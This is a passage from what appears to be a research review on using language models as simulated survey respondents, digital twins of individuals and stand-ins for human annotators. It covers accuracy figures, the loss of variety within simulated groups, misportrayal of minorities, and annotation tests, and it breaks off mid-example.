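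Researchers also dispute whether Centaur models human cognition or only behavior. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models only behavior because it proposes no mental mechanisms, and that it could probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating similar behavior as a sign of similar mechanisms.

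Binz and colleagues partly answer these objections. They present Centaur as a first step toward a theory, useful for suggesting and testing explanations, and report that its internal activity matched human brain scans more closely after training. They also found that it predicted people's choices in economic games with 64 percent accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35 percent. So Centaur, as trained, is specific to people, though the same training on artificial players might well have produced a good model of them. The critics seem right that prediction alone doesn't reveal a mechanism. Knowing the mechanism would also help with simulation, because it would give researchers a reason to trust predictions about experiments unlike those in the training data.

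### Training on a small pilot

Most researchers don't have thousands of past answers, but they may be able to run a small pilot. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used a 2020 South Korean survey in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. They treated 74 respondents as the pilot and predicted the other respondents' answers from their demographics, attitudes and use of information. The table shows how well several methods predicted people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

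| Method | Correlation across people | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with all claims at once | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Prompt with one claim at a time | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| One claim at a time, with five pilot respondents as examples | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned on the pilot, answering in text | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned on the pilot, with a classifier | 0.37 | 0.17 |

In the last method, a small added network chooses among the answer options instead of the model writing an answer. This method was clearly better only at matching the distribution. Even its correlation of 0.37 accounts for just 14 percent of the variation between people, and asking about one claim at a time came close without any pilot data. Choi and colleagues ran each method once, so another pilot or training run might change the ranking.

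They also used the pilot to correct the prompted simulations' averages statistically. After correction, all four versions gave almost the same averages, about 2.1 for false claims and 3.1 for true ones on a four-point scale. This suggests that the corrected results came almost entirely from the 74 people. The study leaves out the obvious comparison, an ordinary regression fitted to the same 74 people. With more data, fine-tuning can beat ordinary methods, as it narrowly did in Park and colleagues' study.

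### New questions, new groups and later dates

The gains from training shrink as the test moves further from the training data. Kolluri and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B show this clearly:

| What was new in the test | Distance before training | After training | Resampled human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental conditions | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| Outcome questions | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
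| Entire studies | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.125 |

In the first result, which looks better than human, the model had trained on other conditions of the same studies, usually with the same outcome questions. Most treatments change answers only a little, so a program that copied the distribution from another condition might also score well while predicting that no treatment has any effect. To learn which treatment works, a researcher needs a test of the differences between conditions, which these distances don't provide.

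Trained models seem to generalize better to new groups than to new questions. After Cao and colleagues' training, Llama 3 8B had a similarity of 0.88 for familiar questions in African countries it had not trained on, but only 0.78 for new questions in familiar countries. Suh and colleagues' training helped about as much for age groups, which were absent from the training data, as for the groups that were included. However, the age groups consist of much the same people as the included groups, since the older Americans in the test also belong to parties and regions that the model had trained on.

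A simulator can also improve overall but remain less accurate for some groups. Choi and colleagues checked whether their best simulator reproduced the links between people's traits and their ability to recognize false claims. Agreement with the human data was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives. There were only 215 conservatives, so the true figure for them could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.65, but even 0.65 is well below 0.85.

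There is much less evidence on how well trained simulators predict opinions at later dates, because these studies held out questions, groups or experiments rather than years. Suh and colleagues trained on Pew surveys numbered 61 to 132, but their test questions included some from older surveys, such as survey 26 on guns. Suh and colleagues list changing opinions as an open problem. A model trained on past surveys learns what people thought at the time, so for a repeated question the previous survey's result is again the baseline to beat.

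## Can a model stand in for one particular person?

Digital twins predict people's answers to ordinary survey questions fairly well, but they do much worse on new experiments and on games played for money. Detailed personal data makes the twins better at telling people apart, but it makes the twins' individual answers more accurate only for some questions.

### From a life story to a prediction

Despite the name, most digital twins are not separate models. A twin is usually a long prompt about one person, and the same model plays everyone else too. Park and colleagues built theirs, for 1,052 American adults, as follows:

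1. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours. Its 99 scripted questions came from the American Voices Project, a large interview study, and began with the story of the person's life. It also made up about 80 follow-up questions per interview. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about favorite trails.
2. The participants answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games with real money. They repeated everything but the interview two weeks later.
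3. For each prediction, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both. They removed the answers it had to predict.
4. The model received up to four questions at a time and predicted how this person had answered them.

The original study used GPT-4o, and the latest version, from November 2026, uses Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows accuracy on the General Social Survey, normalized against the participants' own consistency.

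| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and survey answers | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Survey answers | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Some of these figures differ from ones that are still quoted. Park, Zou and colleagues reported 85 percent for the interviews in an earlier version, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, which Stanford lists as a working paper. The newer results leave out 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. Other researchers also quote 0.74 for demographics with GPT-4o, but that number came from a prompt that gave about 18 background facts and left out party, ideology and age.

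Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. The participants consented only to academic use.

Interviews help partly because people reveal answers to questions they weren't asked. For example, someone who says they have been on disability for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. In a check of 200 transcripts by Claude Opus 5.5, the average interview stated or implied the answers to 41 percent of the survey questions. The share was about 70 percent for facts and behavior but about 25 percent for political and moral attitudes. Even on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview twins were 5 points more accurate than simulations based on demographics.

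The twins did much worse at predicting choices in economic games. In one game, a participant splits $5 with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined interview and survey twins were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic simulations and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When the participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. No transcript stated how the person would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Can a generative AI agent accurately mimic my personality* that a two-hour interview captures nowhere near all of a person but seems to be enough to get a sense of their attitudes, which fits these results well.

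### *Twin-2K-500* and the Columbia study

The *Twin-2K-500* dataset contains survey answers from 2,058 people, who responded to 500 questions over four waves, including 279 on personality, 85 testing cognitive abilities and 40 on what they would buy at various prices. Digital twins built from these answers had a normalized accuracy of 88 percent, similar to that of Park and colleagues' twins. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports that the *Twin-2K-500* twins reproduced about half of the behavioral effects tested.

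In 19 studies from Columbia University, Peng and colleagues gave these twins a harder test, with tasks such as judging hiring algorithms or deciding whether to share misinformation. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, a news release about the study's publication in *Science Advances*, reports 1,784 participants.

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, which was 0.119 higher than random answers. GPT-4.1 achieved 0.105 of this gain without any information about the person. Fourteen demographic facts added 0.012, and the person's answers to hundreds of other questions added 0.002.

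The additional answers did raise the average correlation across people, but only to about 0.20. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic simulations might give 3 for both, while full twins might give 3 and 5. Both methods miss each person's rating by one point, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly.

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions:

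- Insufficient individuation: the twins resemble the generic model too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- Stereotyping: the twins rely too heavily on demographics. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by 0.132 on average from those of demographic simulations, and by 0.252 from those of the real people.
- Representation bias: the twins are more accurate for some groups, including people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
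- Ideological bias: the twins lean toward certain opinions. They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins know too much and reason too well. For example, they tended to get factual questions right that many people got wrong.

The comparison behind the second distortion is somewhat biased against the twins, because two simulations by the same model share its tendencies, while human answers contain inconsistency that no twin could predict. The evidence for the first distortion is stronger, since human inconsistency can't explain why so many twins give similar answers.

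The last distortion is harder to measure because models have memorized some published research. People tend to keep whichever option is the default, and the twins showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one. A test that used only famous experiments would have overstated how closely the twins match people.

Peng and colleagues also tried other settings and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

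### Two readings of similar data

Normalized accuracy and correlation measure different things, which partly explains why a twin with a normalized accuracy of 0.92 sounds like a near-copy of a person while one with a correlation of 0.2 sounds like a failure.

Even a generic twin can have a high correlation across one person's answers. To see how high, write person i's answer to question q as

$$y_{iq} = \mu_q + d_{iq}$$

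where $\mu_q$ is the average answer and $d_{iq}$ is the person's deviation from it. A generic twin that always answers $\mu_q$ contains no personal information. Over many questions, its typical correlation with a person's answers is nevertheless about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu) + \operatorname{Var}(d)}}$$

If the deviations vary three times as much as the averages, this comes to 0.5. Across people, such a twin's answers show no relationship with the real ones.

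The gap is just as large in real data. When GPT-4o played the economic games using the interviews, the correlation was 0.51 across each person's five games, but only 0.09 across people within each game. For the five personality traits, the figures were 0.77 and 0.48. The same predictions could therefore support an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion, depending on which correlation is reported.

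In both studies, simulations based on demographics alone were only about one percentage point more accurate than a generic guess. Adding the rest of the data raised accuracy by another 0.2 points in the Columbia study and 12.4 points in Park and colleagues' study.

Scoring explains some of this difference. Park and colleagues count only exact matches, while Peng and colleagues give partial credit. On a five-point scale, correcting an answer that was one step off adds 1 to its score under exact matching but only 0.25 with partial credit. If all of Park and colleagues' 12.4-point gain came from such corrections, it would shrink to 3.1 points with partial credit, which is still much more than 0.2.

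The remaining difference probably comes mostly from the questions. A twin built from survey answers may already have a person's view of sex between young teenagers in its prompt when it predicts whether that person thinks sex before marriage is wrong. In a test with GPT-4o and 100 participants, Park and colleagues removed the whole block of related questions instead of just the one being predicted, and accuracy fell from 64.3 to 60.2 percent. Demographic simulations scored 56.2 percent in the full sample, so the related questions accounted for roughly half of the survey twins' advantage. The twins in the Columbia study often had no such related answers to draw on.

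Some of the Columbia outcomes may also be hard for any method to predict. Peng and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on other participants' answers to the same questions, data the twins did not have. Even with 650 training participants and the full personal data, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did about as well as trees trained on 180 people. The twins' correlation of 0.20 is therefore better than it looks, but still too low to predict what a particular person will do.

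Park and colleagues also repeated one of the Columbia tests with Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations based on demographics matched a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and the actual person 61 percent of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent of the time. Rich data can therefore overcome insufficient individuation, at least on questions like those in the General Social Survey.

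### Making twins from existing data

Many companies have years of survey answers from their customers, though most don't have two-hour interviews with them. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested whether such survey records are enough to build a twin of a particular person. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed households since 1984, and built twins of 500 participants from up to 766 answers each. The twins then predicted the participants' answers to 183 other questions from the panel. The table shows the results for Qwen 3, an open-weight model, answering without a separate reasoning step.

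| Answers in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 38 (demographics) | 0.706 | 0.265 |
| 220 | 0.706 | 0.248 |
| 402 | 0.732 | 0.351 |
| 584 | 0.754 | 0.434 |
| 766 | 0.762 | 0.504 |

The full history raised accuracy by about 11 points, from about 0.65 without any personal information, compared with a gain of 1.4 points in the Columbia study. With reasoning, the correlation reached 0.590, the highest for any model. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain these results, since researchers need a contract to see individual records. But Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the test questions at random from the same survey, and many were about work, income, housing or migration. Only about 4 percent came from the section on attitudes, values and personality. A person's other answers about their job can nearly determine their answer to another question about it, so these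 twins may be much worse at predicting reactions to a new product.

Adding the first 182 answers to the demographics did not improve Qwen 3's accuracy. Kinzinger and Hartmann had ranked the questions by how evenly people's answers were spread, expecting questions that divide people to be the most informative, but adding questions in random order worked just as well. A question can divide people sharply and still be unrelated to the one being predicted.

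*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) addresses this problem by choosing different evidence for each prediction. Its program reads the new question, identifies the traits or abilities the answer may depend on, and searches the person's earlier answers for signs of them. For a question about a risky investment, for example, it might look for earlier choices between gambles. The paper tests the method on *Twin-2K-500* and scores each prediction against the person's answers on two occasions, which helps separate the twin's errors from the person's inconsistency.

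Researchers can also summarize a person's history instead of including all of it, but the effect on accuracy varies. In the German data, replacing a written summary with the original questions and answers raised accuracy from 0.657 to 0.755 for Ministral 3, a smaller model, but only from 0.759 to 0.762 for Qwen 3. Peng and colleagues found that a short summary worked about as well as the full record. Park and colleagues lost less than one point by reducing interviews to bullet points, which suggests that the facts people mention matter more than how they talk.

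### Testing twins like a personality questionnaire

A psychologist who develops a questionnaire checks whether it separates people with high scores from those with low ones. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) applies this kind of check to twins from six models. Besides accuracy and both kinds of correlation, it measures how a twin's error changes with the person's actual answer. If the error is the twin's answer minus the person's, the slope is

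$$b = r\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{twin}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}} - 1$$

where r is the correlation across people and each σ is a standard deviation. A perfect twin has a slope of 0, and one that gives everyone the same answer has a slope of −1. With a correlation of 0.2 and 70 percent of the human variation, the slope is −0.86. If someone's answer is two points above average, their twin's will be only about 0.3 points above average.

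Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable. If people's answers on two occasions have a correlation of 0.8 and vary equally, the change from the first answers to the second has a slope of −0.2 against the first. Slopes far below −0.2 are a problem for anyone interested in unusual people, such as a clinician screening for severe anxiety. Di Cursi and colleagues likewise found that many models' personality predictions stayed close to their predictions for people in general. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

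### What more personal data buys

Richer data improves predictions for individual twins and also makes a set of twins more realistic as a group. In Park and colleagues' study, survey answers simulated from demographics varied 70 percent as much as people's real answers, and those from twins built with interviews and survey answers varied 87 percent as much. The gap in accuracy between the most and least predictable ideological groups shrank from 7.9 to 5.2 points, which equals the gap in how consistently people in these groups repeat their own answers. For the median of eight distortions, the additional data removed about half of the error.

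Hyper-rationality in the economic games was the exception and did not improve. Effects in five simulated experiments also remained far too large. The typical effect was 8.2 times the human effect with demographics and 4.9 times with the full data.

Better models improve accuracy modestly. In a test on 50 participants with the same interviews and prompt, accuracy rose by 5 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, reaching 70 percent, compared with 80 percent for the participants' own consistency. People who skip follow-up surveys may be harder to simulate. Twins of those who didn't return for the second round were about 4 points less accurate.

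The data doesn't always have to be extensive. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. They paid participants $60 for the first round, including the interview, and suggest that this expense makes sense when researchers will reuse the twins for many related questions. The questions should be related because an interview about fashion, for example, would be a poor basis for predicting exercise habits.

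Suppose a charity wants to call the most receptive tenth of a large mailing list, and receptiveness follows a bell curve. A perfect predictor would pick people who average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With the Columbia study's correlations, people picked using demographic simulations would average 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, and people picked using full twins would average 0.35. If the twins did as well as the best ones in the German study, the average would be about 1.04. The improvement from 0.25 to 0.35 could be worth having if the charity already holds the data, but it might not justify the cost of a 500-question survey.

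## Why do simulated people come out too alike, and whose views suffer?

Simulated people are too alike because language models tend to give the typical answer for a description, while real people who fit that description disagree with one another. Simulations are most likely to leave out people who hold a minority view within their own group. Models are also less accurate at simulating ethnic minorities and people with less education or lower incomes.

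Simulations of groups can have three faults that are easy to confuse. Flattening is the loss of variety within a group, as when 60 percent of a union's members support a strike but every simulated member does. Caricature is the exaggeration of traits that people associate with a group, as when simulated union members bring up strikes in response to a question about gardening. Misportrayal is describing a group as outsiders see it. Simulated blind people might dwell on living in darkness, while real ones complain about badly designed websites. A simulation can misportray a group without flattening it, since outsiders hold many different clichés about the group.

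### Tests of caricature and misportrayal

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed measuring caricature in free text by individuation and exaggeration. Individuation is whether text written for a persona differs recognizably from text written for a default persona. Exaggeration is how strongly the text amplifies the features that link the persona to the topic. A caricature scores high on both, while a simulation with low individuation is generic. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of AI agents, reproduced the test with 15 personas and 30 pairs of topics.

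Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's simulations were most caricatured for political and marginalized groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics. Perhaps a bland topic gives the model little to write about besides the persona. Both scores compare a model's texts with one another, not with what real people write, so a group that really does talk differently could also score high.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 human participants in a series of studies covering 16 demographic identities. Some participants spoke for their own group and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For a number of identities, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. The models' answers also varied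 less than those of real group members.

### Variety within groups and between them

Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support a policy. If each simulated person gives their group's most likely answer, support becomes 100 percent in the first group and 0 percent in the second, and the gap grows from 20 points to 100. If the model instead shifts its probabilities halfway toward an even split, support becomes 55 and 45 percent, and the gap shrinks to 10 points.

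The law of total variance divides the variety in a set of answers into two parts. With Y for the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and G for the group,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid G)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid G])$$

The first term is the average variance within the groups, and the second is the variance between the groups' averages. In a group where a share p says yes, the variance is p(1 − p).

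| | Gap | Within groups | Between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20 points | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.25 |
| Most likely answer | 100 points | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.25 |
| Pulled toward the middle | 10 points | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

The total is always the same, and overall support is always 50 percent. A researcher who compared only the overall average and standard deviation would find nothing wrong with either simulation.

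Always giving a group's most likely answer exaggerates the gap between two groups when their majorities disagree and erases it when they agree. For example, if 80 percent of one group and 55 percent of another support a policy, everyone simulated in both groups will support it, and the 25-point gap disappears.

Real simulations show a similar shift from variety within groups to variety between them. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the attributes of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They then compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. In the table, the variance of the human answers is set to 1. The models' within-profile and total figures are approximate, calculated from two ratios in the study.

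| | Explained by the persona | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The overall spread of Gemini's answers was close to the human level, at about 94 percent of the human standard deviation, but the answers differed far too much between people with different profiles and far too little among people with similar ones. The simulated answers were also more typical than real ones. Their correlation with the estimated average answer for a profile was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. Their correlation with the actual answers of the person described was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

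### The most likely answer and post-training

One proposed cause is that models learn to be right as often as possible. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models about abortion and unauthorized immigrants, and found that the models severely underrepresented minority opinions within groups. They also prove that a model that gets credit only for matching people's answers should always give the most common opinion, so scoring by accuracy favors simulators whose answers vary too little.

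Pretraining, however, scores a model on the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, and the model scores best under that rule by giving each answer a probability equal to its true share. The proof better describes a researcher who keeps only the most likely answer, and it may also describe some kinds of post-training.

Post-training can concentrate probability even when annotators are divided. When developers use reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting point, the ideal result has a known form. With $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability of answer y before training, r(y) for its score from the reward model and β for the strength of the penalty,

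$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives answer A 60 percent of the time and answer B otherwise, and annotators prefer A by 60 to 40. That preference puts A's score about 0.4 points above B's. Training then raises A's share of the model's answers to 69 percent if β is 1, and to 99 percent if β is 0.1.

Most of the direct evidence for this loss of variety doesn't come from simulated surveys. Kirk and colleagues (2024), whom Suchecki and Florès cite, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's output significantly less diverse than training on example answers alone. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) asked GPT-3.5 the same questions repeatedly and got identical or nearly identical answers to several, even though the questions had no correct answer. In surveys, Hu and colleagues found with SimBench that instruction tuning, a form of post-training,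 improved predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions that divide people. As Suchecki and Florès acknowledge, none of this proves that post-training caused the lack of variety in the models they tested.

### Text about a group by other people

Misportrayal probably begins in pretraining. People rarely state their demographic identity when they write, so a blind person's post about cooking is usually indistinguishable from anyone else's in the training data. The phrase "a blind person" appears mostly in text about blindness, which sighted people usually write. A persona prompt containing this phrase therefore tends to make the model draw more on text about blind people than on text by them. This limits Argyle and colleagues' idea that the right context selects a group's own way of thinking. The idea should work better for groups whose members often state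 their identity, such as committed partisans.

If this is right, models should do worse on experiences that outsiders seldom write about accurately. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found some evidence of this by comparing three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to technology. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions they erased real differences between groups in access to services and other lived experiences. Models can also do badly on groups that aren't generally disadvantaged, such as Republicans, for whom Smith and colleagues at Pew found especially large errors.

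The models' answers for particular groups were also less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. That average is a demanding baseline because it comes from real people, but a simulation that only understated the differences between groups would still beat it. In the 60/40 example, the average is wrong by 10 points for each group, while the simulation that pulls the groups toward the middle is wrong by 5. A simulation does worse than the average only if it gets the overall level wrong, reverses the differences or more than doubles them.

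### When one trait decides everything

A persona prompt gives the model only a few facts about a person. In real life, income and religion influence a person's views alongside thousands of other things that no survey records. Wang and colleagues warn that identity prompts can essentialize people, which means treating an identity as if it determined what its members think.

Suchecki and Florès measured how much each fact contributed to the answers. Personal values, such as the importance someone places on tradition, accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. The fact closest in meaning to the question usually had the most influence. When they withheld it, the next most important fact became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions.

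The simulated people's answers to different questions were also too closely related. Suchecki and Florès calculated the number of effective dimensions in the answers, which would be 15 if the answers to all 15 questions were unrelated and 1 if a single trait determined them all. The number was 9.7 for real people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

Some prompts encourage this. Morris and Leff told GPT-5.2 to "think hard about how each of your individual traits should impact your response". Morris and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to start with the persona's party and ideology and work out what positions these imply. Such reasoning can still help with totals, and in their test it reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompt backfired on most questions because the simulated respondents treated the news summary's national picture as an instruction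 for how to answer, and became more alike.

### Why Pew and Verasight found opposite errors

Smith and colleagues found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers nearly universal, whereas Verasight found differences that were too small. These opposite results may come from how the models answered. If each of Pew's simulated respondents gave only the most likely answer, we would expect some answers to be nearly universal. Verasight used probabilities in both its national survey and its Senate forecasts, and a model that outputs 55 percent when the true figure is 60 will narrow the gaps between groups.

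This explanation only partly fits Verasight's national survey, because cautious percentages should have shrunk all the gaps. Morris and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 pulled Democrats and Republicans toward an even split, but they didn't find this problem for Black people, young people or college graduates. Race, age and education came from census records, while Verasight's statistical models assigned the personas' politics. The main cause may be that some personas were given political traits that didn't fit together. Suppose 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans support a policy, but a fifth of the personas in each party have traits that make the model answer as it would for the other party. Support then becomes 74 and 26 percent, and the gap falls from 80 to 48 points, even if the model makes no mistakes. Pew used digital twins, which avoid this problem if all of a twin's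 traits come from one real person.

Another Verasight test seems to contradict the explanation at first. GPT-5.2 picked single answers in Morris and Leff's study, yet they report that it pulled the overall shares toward the middle. For every additional 10 points in an option's human share, the simulated share rose by only 8.2. But a slope below 1 can also result from imprecise predictions. With a slope of 0.82 and equal averages, the standard deviations of the shares satisfy

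$$\sigma_{\text{sim}}^2 = 0.64\,\sigma_{\text{human}}^2 + \text{RMSE}^2$$

where RMSE is the root mean square error. It can't be smaller than the average error, which was 14.5 points. The simulated shares were therefore more spread out than the human ones unless the human shares had a standard deviation above about 24 points, which is unlikely when the average share is 17 percent. Single answers probably did make the results more extreme, as the explanation predicts, although this test concerns the whole population and not the gaps between groups.

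Ratto's study is harder to explain this way. Given persona prompts, the same models exaggerated group differences on some topics, compressed them on others, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Choosing each group's most likely answer could exaggerate differences where the groups' majorities disagree and compress them where they agree, but it wouldn't explain why the wrong groups stood out. The answer format is probably one cause among several. A direct test would be to ask the same model the same questions with the same personas twice, once for single answers and once for probabilities.

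### What the remedies repair

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy. At temperature T, the program replaces each probability p with one proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 turns a split of 99 to 1 into 91 to 9, which restores some variety. But it also turns an accurate split of 60 to 40 into 55 to 45. If another group accurately splits 40 to 60, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 20 points to 10. No single setting suits every question. Turning 99 to 1 into 60 to 40 would take a temperature of about 11, far above the range in which models write coherent sentences.

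The variety added by a higher temperature is also random. It changes each answer separately, while real people with the same profile differ for reasons that affect many of their answers. Merely rerunning the same persona adds even less variety. In Suchecki and Florès's test, the variation between runs was only 12 percent as large as the variation among people left unexplained by the persona.

A prompt can use a name instead of a label, introducing someone as Lakshmi Raman rather than "an Indian woman". The name suggests an identity without making it the subject, so the model may draw less on text written about the group. This addresses misportrayal, but a name also suggests an age and a social class, and it can't show that someone is blind or unemployed. Wang and colleagues found that remedies of this kind, including higher temperature, reduced the faults without removing them.

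Asking a model for a whole distribution restores variety that single answers lose, because 40 percent opposition can appear as 40 percent. Some of that variety may still come from the researchers. Morris and colleagues, for instance, told GPT-5.4 that "don't know" should get 18 to 35 percent on unfamiliar policy questions. Distributions also don't describe individual people, and in Kumagae and Kaneko's test, answers drawn independently from such distributions covered real people poorly.

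Base models, which have had no post-training, avoid the concentration that post-training causes, but they still misportray people because they learned from the same text as post-trained models. Their variety may also be meaningless, like the nearly even splits that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got when they shuffled the answer options. Fine-tuning on real answer distributions produces a more realistic amount of variety, but it requires human data.

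### When different models give the same answers

Using several models may not restore variety, because the models may resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different language models give strikingly similar answers even on open-ended tasks, and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, it reports that when models were asked to write a metaphor involving time, their answers fell into just two clusters.

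Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined this example and found that the answers don't form two clusters. They also object to the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. This shared topic accounts for much of the reported similarity, but not all of it. They leave open whether the Hivemind is real, but found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse, contrary to the original conclusion that only changes in training would be adequate.

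Combining models improves survey estimates less when the models make the same errors. If two models each have a typical error of 10 points, averaging their estimates reduces it to 7.1 points when their errors are unrelated, but only to 9.5 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. When Morris and colleagues combined a GPT model with a Claude model, the average error hardly changed, which suggests that the two shared most of their errors. Ratto, however, found that models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Averaging might help more with such errors, but it can't restore the disagreement within a group if both models leave it out.

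## Can language models replace human annotators?

Language models can often replace human annotators on tasks where people broadly agree about the right label. But fairly accurate labels can still lead a study to the wrong conclusion. And where annotators disagree for good reason, giving a model their age, race, gender and education does little to help it predict each person's label.

Annotation tasks range from sorting tweets by political topic to rating how offensive a comment is. There is a correct answer to whether a tweet is about content moderation, at least once a researcher has defined the topic, so if two annotators disagree, one of them has probably made a mistake. But two people who disagree about how offensive a comment is may both be right about how it strikes them.

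### The first comparison with crowdworkers

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Both followed the same written instructions to label 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by identifying a tweet's topic or its stance on a US internet law. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost about a thirtieth as much, at less than a third of a cent per label.

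Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with trained political science students, counting only texts on which two students had agreed. This excludes many of the hardest texts and means that ChatGPT could match the students but not outperform them. ChatGPT was more accurate than these crowdworkers, but its accuracy was sometimes low. On relevant-or-irrelevant decisions, where random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, its accuracy ranged from 83 percent for tweets by members of Congress to 59 percent for newer tweets about content moderation.

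Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for two students and 56 percent for two crowdworkers. High agreement between runs doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a program that labeled every tweet irrelevant would also be perfectly consistent.

Other early comparisons also favored the models. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes one in which GPT-4 labeled political tweets better than human annotators and another in which open-source models beat crowdworkers.

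### The alternative annotator test

An accuracy of 80 percent may be excellent or poor, depending on how often another person would have given the same labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with each human annotator in turn:

1. At least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
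2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people agree with the model's label, and what share agree with the label of the person left out.
3. The researcher counts how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Because the model's labels are much cheaper, it may trail the person by up to a set margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
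5. The model wins against the person if a statistical test shows that it trails by less than the margin.
6. The researcher repeats this for every person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

With ρ for the shares of items counted in step 3, the model wins against person j if the data show that

$$\rho_j^{\text{model}} > \rho_j^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

Suppose three crowdworkers, Ann, Ben and Cara, label 100 comments as offensive or not. On 8 comments, all three agree but the model disagrees with them, which counts against the model in every comparison. On 14 comments, Ann disagrees with the other two and the model sides with them. The same happens to Ben on 10 comments and to Cara on 2. Every other comparison is a tie.

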